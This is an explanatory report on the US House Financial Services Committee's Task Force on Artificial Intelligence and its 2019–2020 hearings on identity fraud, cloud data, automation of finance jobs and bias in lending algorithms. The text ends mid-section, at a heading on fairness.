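# The House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, 2019–2020, and the committee's later work on AI

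## How the task force was set up and who led it

The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary panel of the US House Committee on Financial Services. It held six hearings between June 2019 and July 2020, most of them on AI's current or possible near-term effects on lending, fraud, data storage and jobs in finance. Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, chaired it throughout. French Hill of Arkansas and then Barry Loudermilk of Georgia, both Republicans, served as ranking member, the panel's senior minority-party member. The committee revived the panel in 2021, again under Foster.

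### The committee and its powers

The House does most of its detailed work in standing committees, each with a fixed list of subjects. Committee members question witnesses, oversee the federal agencies in their field and amend bills before the whole House votes on them. The House Financial Services Committee's *Report on the Activity of the Committee on Financial Services* (2021) lists banking, deposit insurance, monetary policy, insurance, securities, credit and housing among its subjects. The committee oversees agencies including the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It also handles the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other protected traits. In 2019 and 2020 the committee had 34 Democrats and 26 Republicans, with Maxine Waters of California as chair and Patrick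 McHenry of North Carolina as ranking member.

A task force has less power than a subcommittee. The committee's six subcommittees handled permanent business, and the chair can authorize a subcommittee to amend bills and report to the full committee. The House Financial Services Committee's *Reauthorizing the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later renewal, authorizes the task force to hold hearings, conduct investigations and report findings and recommendations to the committee. The law firm Jones Day had described the original panel in the same terms in *House Financial Services Committee Creates Task Forces to Examine Fintech and AI*. Its functions did not include amending or passing bills. Foster could not compel testimony because the committee's rules gave the subpoena power to Waters.

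The task force's record is mostly discussion at hearings, and the rules kept that discussion short. Witnesses filed written statements in advance, spoke for five minutes each and then took questions from members, who alternated between the parties and also had five minutes each. Members and witnesses often cited studies that nobody had time to examine, so the panel did not necessarily check the figures that appear in the transcripts. Members could follow up by letter. On January 16, 2020, for example, Foster joined Waters and three other Democrats in asking the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, about the benefits and drawbacks of alternative data in mortgage lending. Alternative data is information outside the usual credit file, such as education or online behaviour, that lenders use to judge borrowers.

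Witnesses mostly used "AI" to mean machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or decide new cases. For example, a lender might have records of a million old loans. A conventional programmer would write the lending rules by hand, such as rejecting anyone whose debts exceed a certain share of income. With machine learning, the programmer feeds in the old records, including who repaid, and the software adjusts the weight on each piece of information until its predictions fit the known results. The lender then uses the finished model to estimate each new applicant's chance of default.

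Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, gave much the same account at the first hearing, transcribed in the House Financial Services Committee's *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). She was worried because such models draw inferences about people's identities, preferences and likely behaviour, and can treat similar people differently for no relevant reason. If the old loan records reflect discrimination, a model can learn to discriminate too. A model that combines hundreds of inputs may also lack explainability, the ability to say which inputs affected a given decision, and by how much.

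### Founding, expiry and extension

Waters announced the task force on May 9, 2019, and named as its chair Foster, a physicist who had worked at Fermilab before he entered Congress. The same day, she announced a parallel Task Force on Financial Technology, chaired by Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat. The committee adopted both founding resolutions by unanimous consent in a session that also dealt with five bills, as Grear reported in *Bill Passed to Protect Consumers and Small Businesses* (2019).

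The Office of Rep. Foster's *Foster Named Chair of Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2019) lists four subjects for the new panel:

- uses of machine learning in financial services and in their regulation
- algorithms and big data, and how to manage the risks
- digital identification and the fight against fraud
- automation and its effect on jobs, in finance and in the wider economy

Bias is not on the list by name, though it became one of the panel's main subjects. The panel's work also overlapped with that of Lynch's task force, which was assigned to study alternative data in underwriting, the process of deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. Lynch's task force held a hearing on that subject in July 2019, so some of the committee's early evidence on automated lending is in its transcripts.

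Both task forces were meant to be temporary. Jones Day and another law firm, Orrick, in *House Financial Services Committee creates fintech, AI task forces* (2019), gave their expiry date as December 9, 2019. Foster's panel still met twice in 2020, because the committee had planned to renew it. In a memorandum of December 5, 2019, the House Financial Services Committee's *December 10, 2019 Full Committee Markup* (2019), staff told members to expect a resolution establishing the AI task force for six months from January 7, 2020, with the same scope and with Foster still as chair. (A markup is a session at which members amend and vote on bills.)

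The committee held the markup on December 10 and 11, just after the first mandate had run out, so it was technically creating the panel again. The Electronic Transactions Association, which represents payments companies, wrote in support in *ETA Statement of Support for Reestablishing Task Forces in 2020* (2019). Members agreed to the resolution by voice vote, according to *House Financial Services Committee Markup* (2019), an account by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA. They were divided over most of the consumer bills on the same agenda. The bill on student debt collection, for example, passed 32 to 24.

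The length of the second mandate is less clear. Staff described a six-month term, but according to SIFMA, Waters presented the resolution as renewing the task force for the coming year. Six months from January 7 would have ended in early July 2020, around the time of the panel's last hearing on July 8. But Lynch's task force, which the staff memorandum put on the same timetable, met as late as September 29. The committee either adopted a longer term than its staff had described, which seems the simpler explanation, or extended the panels again during 2020.

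### The ranking Republican

The top Republican post on the task force changed hands in October 2019, so sources disagree about who held it. Hill, who had it first, accepted the post on both new task forces in a May 9 tweet, which Ripon Advance quoted in *Hill named top Republican on two new House Financial Services task forces*. He appears as ranking member in the transcripts of the June, September and October hearings, though Denver Riggleman, a Virginia Republican, acted in his place at the October 18 hearing.

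That same day, the Office of Rep. Loudermilk announced in *Rep. Loudermilk's Weekly Newsletter* (2019) that McHenry had chosen Loudermilk to lead the Republicans on the panel. McHenry took the formal step on October 29, when he offered the House Financial Services Committee resolution *Electing Minority Members to the taskforces of the Committee on Financial Services* (2019). It lists Loudermilk as ranking member of the AI panel and leaves Hill off that panel. Hill remained an ordinary member of the financial technology task force, where Tom Emmer of Minnesota took over his leadership role.

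Later documents are slightly inconsistent on this point. According to SIFMA's account of the December markup, McHenry announced that Loudermilk "will assume" the role, which suggests the change was new, but committee staff had written five days earlier that he would continue in it. The written testimony of Henry-Nickie (2020), a Brookings fellow who appeared on February 12, 2020, opens with a greeting to Ranking Member Hill. This appears to be a slip, since Loudermilk had held the post for more than three months and was still listed in it two weeks later in a second McHenry resolution, the House Financial Services Committee's *Electing Minority Members to the subcommittees and taskforces* (2020).

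By the date of that second resolution, Hill was ranking member of the subcommittee on national security, international development and monetary policy, which may be why he gave up the task forces. In June 2026, as chairman of the full committee, he offered the resolution in the House Financial Services Committee's *Reauthorizing the Task Force on Monetary Policy, Treasury Market Resilience* (2026).

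At the first hearing, the panel had seven Democrats (Foster, Emanuel Cleaver, Katie Porter, Sean Casten, Alma Adams, Sylvia Garcia and Dean Phillips) and six Republicans (Hill, Loudermilk, Riggleman, Ted Budd, Trey Hollingsworth and Anthony Gonzalez). Hill's departure left five Republicans, and that number did not change when Van Taylor of Texas replaced Gonzalez in February 2020. The change of leader probably made little difference to the Republican position. Loudermilk, who has a background in information security, said in his office's *Rep. Loudermilk Appointed as Lead Republican on the Task Force* that he wanted federal rules to "foster innovation, not stifle it", which was close to what Hill had said at the start.

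### The opening statements and the hearings

Foster came to the first hearing, on June 26, 2019, almost straight from giving a speech at a conference on digital identity. He began with the benefits. More than 50 million Americans had no bank account or made little use of banks, he said, and better underwriting models could bring many of them credit. Then he set out what he wanted the panel to find out over the next six months:

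- How can anyone be sure that an AI underwriting model is not biased?
- Who is accountable when a model is a black box and nobody can explain its decision?
- Where does the data come from, who protects it, and under what law?
- Will the need for very large datasets push business towards the biggest firms? Foster feared that small community banks would go the way of small community newspapers.
- How many jobs in finance will AI displace, and which ones? He expected some of the best-paid positions to go, as well as those of bank tellers.

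On jobs, he cited a Deloitte study that he said found 75 percent of financial firms were planning to replace people with technology. The figure does not show how many jobs would be replaced or when.

Hill shared several of these concerns. He wanted regulators and firms to have an audit trail and to understand how a model reaches its decisions, and he asked for assurance that AI would not introduce bias into lending. But he put himself in the "cup half full" camp and spent more time on what firms stood to gain: cheaper compliance with money-laundering rules, better fraud detection, quicker property valuations, and loans for people banks had passed over.

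Hill's argument relied on two figures. The first came from a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, in which online lenders discriminated 40 percent less than loan officers who met applicants face to face. This is a point in favour of the software, since the fair comparison is with the human decisions it replaces, but the online lenders still discriminated. The second was a World Economic Forum forecast that by 2022 machines and algorithms would create about 130 million jobs and displace 75 million, for a net gain that Hill put at 58 million. (The rounded figures give 55 million.) Foster had asked about finance, but the forecast covered work in general, so even if it proved right, finance could still lose jobs while other industries gained them.

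The two men largely agreed on what to ask but expected different answers, and neither had much evidence yet. The hearings that followed covered most of Foster's list, though none focused mainly on what would happen to small banks.

| Date | Title | Subject | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2019 | Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence | Overview of AI in finance, including lending and bias | Hill |
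| September 12, 2019 | The Future of Identity in Financial Services | Identity fraud and digital identification | Hill |
| October 18, 2019 | AI and the Evolution of Cloud Computing | Storage of financial data by outside cloud companies | Hill (Riggleman acting) |
| December 6, 2019 | Robots on Wall Street | Automated trading and jobs in finance | Loudermilk |
| February 12, 2020 | Equitable Algorithms | Bias in lending and other financial algorithms | Loudermilk |
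| July 8, 2020 | Exposure Notification and Contact Tracing | AI in the response to COVID-19 | Loudermilk |

The House Financial Services Committee's activity report for 2019 and 2020 dates the AI task force's last hearing to July 9. Of the six subjects, contact tracing was the furthest from the original mandate, and the task force took it up only because of the pandemic. The autumn hearings kept much closer to the May 2019 plan. They began with identity fraud, the subject of Foster's speech on the morning of the first hearing.

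## Identity fraud, cloud storage and jobs: the hearings of September to December 2019

### September 12: proving who someone is

Foster opened the identity hearing with an estimate that thieves had taken almost $15 billion from American consumers online in 2018, and he thought the real total was probably much higher. Amy Walraven, a fraud consultant who had spent ten years at JPMorgan Chase, had just briefed him privately on the criminals' methods, but he thought it unwise to repeat them in public. The transcript, the House Financial Services Committee's *The Future of Identity in Financial Services* (2020), therefore only outlines the main threat, synthetic identity fraud.

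Walraven explained that in synthetic identity fraud a criminal invents a person instead of posing as a real one, typically by combining a real Social Security number with a different name and date of birth and an address the criminal controls. The criminal opens accounts under the invented identity, builds up a financial record, then takes out a large loan and vanishes. Jeremy Grant spoke for the Better Identity Coalition, a group of 22 companies that wanted better ways to verify people online. In his written statement, *The Future of Identity in Financial Services*, Grant (2019) explained that fraudsters look for children's Social Security numbers because credit bureaus have no record of them yet. The child may not discover the bad debts until age 18. Grant cited a Federal Reserve estimate that this fraud costs $6 billion a year, and said other estimates ran to $8 billion.

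Hill asked Walraven to explain again how the fraud worked, and her answer showed why banks struggle to catch it. The fraudster passes every later check because he chose the password and made up the mother's maiden name. The checks confirm that the same person has come back without testing whether the identity is real.

Grant traced much of the trouble to the Social Security number. It works well enough as an identifier, a label that tells one Jeremy Grant from the hundreds of others. But banks and agencies also came to use it as an authenticator, proof that a caller is that Jeremy Grant, which works only if the number is secret. After years of data breaches, criminals could buy one for a dollar or two. Security questions have the same weakness. In 2015 attackers who could answer them accessed the tax data of more than 700,000 people through an Internal Revenue Service website.

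Grant considered passwords no better. He told the panel that 81 percent of cyber attacks exploit weak or stolen passwords. In writing, he applied the figure only to hacking attacks in Verizon's annual study of breaches, and at one point he tied it to 2016.

He wanted everyone to stop treating the Social Security number as a secret, but he did not want to replace it. He argued that replacement would cost tens of billions of dollars and that companies would link each new number to the old one. He favoured logging in with phones and computers that keep a cryptographic key in a protected chip and use it only after matching the owner's fingerprint or face on the device. The key never leaves the device, so a thief cannot steal it from the bank.

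Opening an account is harder, because the bank has never met the customer. Grant thought the private sector could not solve this alone. Only government issues authoritative proof of identity, and those documents are mostly designed to be shown in person. In his example, a woman applying for an account online opens a driver's licence app on her phone, unlocks it with her fingerprint and asks the motor vehicle department to confirm her details to the bank, which it does. He stressed that this did not require a national identity card.

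The Social Security Administration was already building a simpler service under a 2018 law. It would give banks a yes-or-no answer on whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match its records. That should catch a child's number attached to an invented adult, though not a thief who has all three of a real person's details. Grant asked for four further steps:

- a White House initiative to decide which other agencies should offer such checks, and to see that they have the money
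- standards for security and privacy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology
- a government centre of expertise to help agencies build the services
- grants to help state motor vehicle departments do the same

Foster took up much of this plan in his Improving Digital Identity bill, which he introduced in 2020 and again in 2021. It did not become law in either Congress.

Anne Washington, a professor of data policy at New York University, was more concerned about errors that affect honest customers. In her hypothetical example, a firm has 10 million clients and an AI system that works 99 percent of the time. The system would still fail 100,000 people, who might be refused emergency credit, a mortgage or a business loan. The example treats every error as a wrongful refusal, although some errors would let fraudsters through. It also assumes that each client is checked only once.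 If the system checked everyone ten times a year and its errors were random, about 956,000 clients would experience at least one.

Real errors would probably affect the same people repeatedly, as they did in the cases Washington described. In her written statement in *The Future of Identity in Financial Services*, Washington (2019) described Lisa S. Davis, a novelist in New York State who shared her full name and date of birth with another woman there. Official records confused the two for 18 years. When Davis disputed traffic violations that were not hers, officials assumed she was lying and told her to plead guilty.

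Washington used the birthday problem to explain why such coincidences are more common than people expect. A group of 23 people contains 253 possible pairs. Each pair has a 364 in 365 chance of not sharing a birthday, and multiplying that chance by itself 253 times gives about a one in two chance that no pair matches, so the chance of a match is also about one in two. With 75 people, a match is almost certain. A national database contains vastly more pairs. Loudermilk had seen such a case himself on a White House visit, when the Secret Service pulled aside a woman whose identical twin had the same full name and a Social Security number that differed by one digit.

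Washington wanted people to have a way to dispute such errors. She thought it logical to extend the law on credit reports to cover new data sources, but she put more emphasis on companies setting their own data policies. This is hard to reconcile with her other point that businesses have little financial reason to fix small errors.

Republicans were most interested in Canada's system, which lets people use their bank login to reach government services. Andre Boysen, whose company SecureKey ran it, said the Canadian government spent $970 million on checking users' identities from 2004 to 2012, and roughly $200 million from 2012 to 2018. On those figures the yearly cost fell by nearly three-quarters, though Boysen was describing his own company's product. McHenry was keen to try something similar in the United States.

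Walraven doubted that banks know their customers, because people already hold bank accounts under synthetic identities. A system that relies on the banks' word could spread those false identities further. Foster concluded that everyone who wants a secure digital identity must at some point appear in person, probably before a government body, and give biometrics such as fingerprints. Grant was nervous about putting biometrics in a central database. In 2015 hackers had taken his security clearance file from the federal personnel office, along with his fingerprints, which he could not change. He preferred to build on the driver's licence, but only 87 percent of adults have one, and people who have been homeless or evicted may have lost the papers they need to get one.

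### October 18: bank data in the cloud

The next hearing was about where banks keep their customers' data. Cloud computing means renting storage and computing power from another company over the internet. According to a House Financial Services Committee staff memo, *AI and the Evolution of Cloud Computing* (2019), banks already used it for email, human resources and software testing. They were slower to move payments and other core systems to the cloud, though many analysts expected large banks to move most of their computing there within five to ten years.

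Meredith Broussard, a computer scientist turned journalist at New York University, worried that cloud computing would be concentrated in a few companies. In the hearing transcript, *AI and the Evolution of Cloud Computing* (House Financial Services Committee, 2020), she says that Amazon has 48 percent of the cloud market and that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba together have 76 percent worldwide. The staff memo gives the same figures, which come from the research firm Gartner. Both are worldwide shares for 2018 and cover only rented infrastructure such as servers, not software that people use over the internet. They include customers of every kind, so they do not measure how much American bank data Amazon held.

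A failure at one large cloud provider could hit many banks at once. Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, compared the cloud to an aeroplane, which is safer than a car but much worse when it crashes.

In July 2019 news broke that an intruder had obtained data on more than 100 million people from Capital One, a bank that stored the data with Amazon. Jordan Brandt, who ran the encryption company Inpher, said the bank could have prevented the breach by spreading its data across several clouds and keeping it encrypted even while computers were processing it. His company sold that technology, and he acknowledged that it needs much more computing power than ordinary processing.

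Whether Amazon or Capital One should have prevented the breach depends on how they divide responsibility for security. Alla Seiffert of the Internet Association, which represented the big American cloud companies, said the provider is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. She compared the provider to an office landlord, who supplies doors that lock but does not decide whom the tenant lets in. Sylvia Garcia, a Texas Democrat, asked for an example that a viewer at home could follow. Seiffert said the provider guards the data centre, while the bank has to secure its own app and the way it handles a loan application, but Garcia said this was still a little unclear.

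Broussard wanted more regulation. She cited a 2014 survey by the Ponemon Institute in which 51 percent of IT professionals rated their own organizations poor at securing data in the cloud. The survey was five years old, and she gave no comparable figure for data that firms kept on their own machines. She also noted that federal examiners had visited an Amazon site in Virginia in April 2019 and had not noticed the Capital One breach. But inspecting Amazon's premises would reveal little about how a bank had set up its own systems, so the missed breach is better evidence for inspecting banks as well as cloud providers than for inspecting more often.

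The staff memo made a stronger case for oversight. Under the Bank Service Company Act, regulators could already examine companies that provide services to banks, including cloud providers. But they had issued little guidance on the cloud since 2012, and the staff doubted that regulators had the expertise. According to press reports, Amazon had balked when the Federal Reserve's examiners asked for more information during the April visit. The credit union regulator had no power to examine credit unions' cloud providers, but a draft bill before the committee would have given it that power.

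Seiffert replied that moving to the cloud makes banks safer, because a small bank in Missouri cannot hire the security staff that Amazon can, and a provider with several sites can keep a service running when one site fails. Grobman had better evidence. He said that when researchers found serious flaws in widely used computer chips, the large cloud companies patched their machines within days, while private data centres usually took weeks or months. This supports the providers' claim that they do their own part well, but it does not show that banks do theirs.

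The American Bankers Association took a middle position. In effect, it wanted more oversight of cloud companies, provided this made banks' own examinations simpler. Its witness, Paul Benda, called it the voice of a $17.9 trillion industry in his written statement, *Testimony of Paul Benda* (2019). He accepted that banks must protect customer data wherever they keep it, and wanted each bank to decide whether to use the cloud. But he complained that providers, under their basic model, try to shift all responsibility for information security to the customer. He asked for a common set of security controls, a clear division of duties in each contract, and a process for providers to warn banks about settings that look unsafe. He also wanted regulators to check the providers' physical security once, so that 5,000 banks would not each have to inspect Amazon.

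Foster also raised the option of making the largest banks keep a second cloud provider on standby. Grobman thought this would help a little, but that a flaw in the bank's own software could affect both copies. Broussard said she had asked many lawyers who should pay after a breach and found no consensus. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether banks keep data on London accounts apart from data on American ones, and Benda did not know. The hearing ended after about an hour, when the House called a vote.

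### December 6: forecasts of job losses

By the December hearing on automation and jobs, Loudermilk had replaced Hill as the senior Republican. Foster began with three forecasts, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Robots on Wall Street* (2020). The committee's staff memo for the hearing, *Robots on Wall Street* (2019), had given members a fourth, from a press report.

| Origin | Jobs covered | Forecast | Date |
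|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | US banking | About 200,000 jobs cut | Within a decade |
| McKinsey | Existing jobs at financial firms | 40 percent could be automated | With 2019 technology |
| McKinsey | Bankers, traders, analysts and other front-office staff | Headcount could fall by almost a third | None given |
| Study cited by staff | Finance and insurance in developed economies | 30 percent at risk | By 2029 |

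These forecasts measure different things. McKinsey's 40 percent is an estimate of what software could do, and a bank may keep a worker it could replace because the software costs too much or customers dislike it. Only Wells Fargo estimated the number of actual cuts, but Foster attributed those losses to "technological efficiencies", while staff attributed them more narrowly to AI and related technologies.

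The two dated forecasts run to 2029, so neither period has ended. The Wells Fargo figure will be difficult to test even then. Spread evenly over ten years, 200,000 jobs is 20,000 a year, or about 0.3 percent of the 6.14 million people then working in American finance and insurance. A merger between large banks or a slump in mortgage lending could easily produce a change of that size. Total employment could also grow while AI removed jobs, if banks were hiring for other reasons. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to it.

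Staff tried to distinguish AI from automation. They described AI as software that copies or surpasses human behaviour and intelligence, and automation as hardware or software that completes a task without human involvement, with or without AI. They gave the example of two financial analysts. One looks for new areas of investment and works out compromises in complex negotiations, and AI can help her do this better. The other mostly downloads data and compiles standard reports, work that ordinary software could take over.

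The example separates tasks from job titles and shows why a bank might automate its reports of suspicious transactions without cutting branch staff, who spend most of their time on other things. But the first analyst's job is safe only as long as software cannot do her work too.

### Who would lose, and who would find new work

Marcos López de Prado, who taught machine learning at Cornell and ran an investment technology firm, thought many of the 6.14 million would lose their jobs. He argued in *Robots on Wall Street* (López de Prado, 2019) that many would lose out because nobody had trained them to work alongside algorithms, not necessarily because machines replaced them. He called retraining urgent and difficult. He also wanted foreign students to be able to stay after their degrees, which Foster and the Indiana Republican Trey Hollingsworth both supported.

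Some of his evidence suggests that retraining would not be enough. He wrote that since 2005 algorithms had fully automated the work of tens of thousands of traders who carried out orders. He also expected firms to replace some of their best-paid researchers with online contests open to millions of outside data scientists. An analyst who learned to code would then have to compete with those outsiders. He offered no figures on how well retraining had worked for people who had already lost jobs in finance.

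Charlton McIlwain, a media scholar at New York University, argued that the groups with the fewest jobs in finance would be most at risk of losing them. Black, Hispanic and Asian workers together made up 22 percent of the financial workforce, he said, and Black workers' share had fallen from 2007 to 2015 at both entry and senior levels.

A small share of the workforce does not by itself make a group more likely to lose jobs. That depends on which jobs its members hold, and McIlwain did not break the figures down by how easily software could do the work. His other argument was better. Black and Latino workers were also scarce in the technology industry, so they would be less likely to get the new jobs that automation created. (He also discussed the study of online mortgage lending that Hill had cited in June.)

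Loudermilk was more hopeful. Electronic trading had displaced many floor traders, he said, but work was growing in coding, cloud management, telecommunications, fibre optics and data analysis. He recalled an early newspaper headline that said man would never fly and shouldn't, and said about a million people now worked in the airline industry. The comparison shows that a new technology can create a large industry, but not whether the people who lost their old jobs got the new ones. Garcia, whose Houston district was mostly working-class, was worried about those people.

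Rebecca Fender of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, cited a survey of the institute's members and candidates. In it, 43 percent expected their role to be substantially different in five to ten years, and another 5 percent expected it to no longer exist. Only about 10 percent of investment professionals were using AI and machine learning in their investment work at the time.

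### Regtech and trading code

López de Prado also had two proposals for regtech, technology that helps firms comply with financial rules or regulators enforce them. The first was to let outsiders search for market manipulation. Regulators would publish trading records with the names removed, and data scientists who found wrongdoing would get a share of the fines. He modeled this on a contest Netflix ran from 2006 to 2009, in which the company released over 100 million film ratings and paid $1 million to the team that improved Netflix's rating predictions by about 10 percent. Netflix could score each entry against ratings it had held back, whereas regulators would have to investigate each accusation. Trading records detailed enough to expose a manipulator might also reveal who the other traders were.

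His second proposal dealt with investment products that look good only by chance. Before selling a strategy, a firm usually runs a backtest, which shows how the strategy would have performed on past data. Suppose a worthless strategy has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the firm tries 20 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An investor who sees only the winner cannot know about the other 19. López de Prado wanted firms to record every backtest, so that auditors could estimate the probability that a result was a fluke and firms could print that probability in their advertising. This seems the more practical of the two ideas, since medical researchers already log all their trials, though a regulator would still need a way to catch firms that left tests out.

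Nasdaq was already using regtech to monitor trading. Martina Rejsjö, who led its market surveillance, said her team ran more than 40 algorithms in real time to spot unusual activity. These looked for patterns staff had defined in advance, so they could miss new tricks and raised many false alarms. Nasdaq had therefore begun training a machine learning model on examples of spoofing, a form of market manipulation. The model gave usable results with 95 percent fewer examples than such training normally needs. Rejsjö did not say how many manipulators it had caught, and she expected people to keep reviewing its output for a long time.

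Loudermilk's main legislative request was to protect trading firms' source code, the instructions that make up their algorithms. He wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to need a subpoena to obtain the code, rather than collecting it in routine examinations. The House had passed a bill requiring this in the previous Congress. He noted that hackers had broken into the Commission's own filing system in 2016, and recalled a rule from his time in military intelligence that you don't keep what you don't need. Kirsten Wegner, who represented automated trading firms, agreed and warned that a thief could use the code to manipulate markets as well as to copy a competitor.

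A subpoena takes time, which could matter if regulators were trying to understand a sudden crash, but nobody at the hearing pressed that objection. Casten worried instead that regulators might not understand the code they obtained. While working in the energy business, he had built an algorithm that cut the variance in his company's revenue forecasts by 90 percent, and he had no idea how it worked. He told Wegner that if he gave her the code, she would not understand it either. He feared that competition would push trading firms towards the most powerful algorithms, which would also be the hardest to understand. López de Prado replied that opaque models tend to be less reliable in finance, because market data is so noisy that they often pick up chance patterns instead of real ones.

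## Bias in lending algorithms, and the hearings of 2020

### How a lending model becomes biased

A lender that cannot explain its algorithm may lose money, as a trading firm may, but it may also turn away people who would have repaid and break the law without knowing it. The task force discussed this problem at its first hearing, in June 2019, and devoted a full hearing to it on February 12, 2020.

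The most obvious cause of bias is old loan records that reflect past discrimination. A lender can avoid copying loan officers' decisions by training the model on who repaid, but it has repayment records only for people who received loans. Rayid Ghani, who taught machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and was one of five witnesses in February, pointed out in *Equitable Algorithms* (2020) that nobody can know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

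Another witness, the University of Pennsylvania computer scientist Michael Kearns, said that a model can discriminate even if its data are fair. He explained that developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible overall, and a small group has little effect on the total (House Financial Services Committee, *Equitable Algorithms*, transcript, 2021). Suppose a lender has 900 white applicants and 100 Black ones. A change that prevents 18 errors about white applicants but adds 10 about Black applicants still cuts the total by eight, so ordinary training will favour it.

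Hiding race from the model does not solve this, because other inputs can stand in for it. In much of the United States, zip code is a good predictor of race. Douglas Merrill, whose company ZestFinance sold lending software, gave a subtler example in June 2019. A used-car lender's model treated high-mileage cars as riskier and borrowers from one state as slightly safer. Neither input looked suspicious, but together they predicted that a borrower was African American and more likely to be denied.

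Alternative data gives a model more of these stand-ins. An applicant's college, for instance, can suggest their race or sex, though not always correctly. Sylvia Garcia, who is Latina, said she would confuse the computer because she had attended both a historically Black college and a women's college.

### What the law requires

ECOA applies to all credit. Besides race, sex and age, it covers colour, religion, national origin, marital status and income from public assistance. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes, so a mortgage lender must obey both laws. Bari Williams, a lawyer who advised technology companies, said at the February hearing that a lender who cut lending to older people could face a Fair Housing Act claim. However, that act does not cover age, so the claim would belong under ECOA.

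Neither law was written with machine learning in mind, and the hardest question is whether a lender is liable for disparate impact, the disproportionate harm a neutral-looking rule does to a protected group. This question matters more for software than for loan officers, because a model has no intentions for a court to examine. According to the House Financial Services Committee staff memo *Equitable Algorithms* (2020), regulators and courts had historically read ECOA as covering disparate impact, but a 2015 Supreme Court decision on the Fair Housing Act started a debate about whether it does. The Trump administration had also proposed housing rules with exemptions that committee staff thought would make biased algorithms very hard to challenge.

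The housing department adopted a version of those rules in September 2020 and reversed it in 2023. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognizing such cases under ECOA, though intentional discrimination remained illegal.

ECOA also entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Congress wrote this requirement into the statute, so regulators cannot abolish it by changing their rules. In practice, a lender using a complicated model therefore needs to be able to explain the model's decisions, whatever happens to disparate impact.

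### June 2019: new laws or better explanations

In her written statement, *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2019), Nicol Turner-Lee asked Congress to modernize civil rights law for online decisions. Her request was fairly modest. She wanted Congress to start by clarifying how existing laws apply, since it passed most of them before the internet. She also wanted companies to write a "bias impact statement" before building a model, setting out its purpose and likely effects, and to audit the model regularly afterwards.

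She also supported regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under lighter rules for a limited time. A sandbox could, for example, let firms collect sensitive data, such as race, to look for bias. The main objection, according to the staff memo for the later hearing, is that a company in a sandbox might escape both enforcement by regulators and lawsuits by customers.

Merrill thought regulators already had the powers they needed. Their 2011 guidance on how banks should check models did not directly address machine learning, and he wanted them to update it. He wanted lenders to adopt the technology, and said his customers had approved 10 percent more credit card applications, 15 percent more car loans and 51 percent more personal loans, with no rise in defaults. But he called machine learning models "opaque and inherently biased", and said most methods for explaining them did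 not work.

His main example was SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the average applicant has a 10 percent risk of default and the model gives one applicant 16 percent. SHAP might attribute 4 points of the difference to her debts and 3 to her short credit history, and subtract 1 for her steady job. To get these figures, it estimates how much each input changes the prediction on average across different combinations of the other inputs.

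This helps a lender explain a rejection, but it is a poor test for discrimination. Race does not appear in the list if the model never received it. In Merrill's used-car example, SHAP could give mileage and home state a modest share each, and nobody would notice what they revealed together. Merrill also complained that such methods could be inconsistent, inaccurate and expensive to run. French Hill put an essay by Merrill's company, "Clarifying Why SHAP Shouldn't Be Used Alone", in the record.

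Merrill told the panel that comparing every pair among 100 inputs would take more computations than there are atoms in the universe, but there are only 4,950 pairs. The difficulty comes from larger combinations, because 100 inputs can form 2¹⁰⁰ different sets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. That is still far fewer than the atoms in the universe, but too many to check one by one, so practical methods use shortcuts. Merrill, who had a product to sell, said his mathematicians had found shortcuts they could prove correct, but nobody at the hearing tested the claim.

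### One mortgage study, two readings

Both sides relied on *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a University of California, Berkeley, study by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues. It examined mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that bear the loss if the borrower defaults. They charge lenders a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, the lender has no default risk of its own to justify charging one of them more. The study could therefore treat a remaining gap in interest rates between racial groups as discrimination.

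Hill's figure of 40 percent less discrimination by online lenders came from this study. Charlton McIlwain cited the study at the December hearing on jobs to show that those lenders still charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more. Both men were right. If a loan officer would overcharge a borrower by 10 dollars and an algorithm would overcharge her by 6, the algorithm reduces the overcharge by 40 percent but does not eliminate it.

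In February, Makada Henry-Nickie of Brookings said the study showed that algorithmic lenders had eliminated discrimination in deciding who got a loan, but charged Black and Hispanic borrowers 5.3 basis points (0.053 of a percentage point) more. On a $300,000 mortgage, that is about $159 in the first year. She appeared to attribute the study's total of $765 million a year in extra interest to algorithmic lenders. Foster had correctly used that figure in June for Black and Latino borrowers generally.

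She also suggested that the software had failed to separate race from credit risk, but the study was designed to take credit risk out of the comparison. Bartlett and colleagues thought it more likely that lenders charged more where they had less competition or where borrowers shopped around less. If so, a more accurate model of default would not close the gap, and a model built to maximize profit might widen it.

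Williams drew a harsher conclusion from the study, that AI had only made lenders more efficient at denying loans and raising rates. She cited rejection rates of 19 percent for Black borrowers and almost 14 percent for Latino borrowers. Barry Loudermilk assumed AI had made these decisions and asked how anyone knew they were wrong. AI probably had not made them, since Turner-Lee had given 19.3 percent as the rejection rate for African American home loan applicants in 2017, against 7.9 percent for white applicants. Loudermilk's question was still fair, because rejection rates alone do not show whether the applicants were similar. Henry-Nickie answered that the concern was a model that systematically rejected minority borrowers because of their race.

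### February 2020: which kind of fairness?

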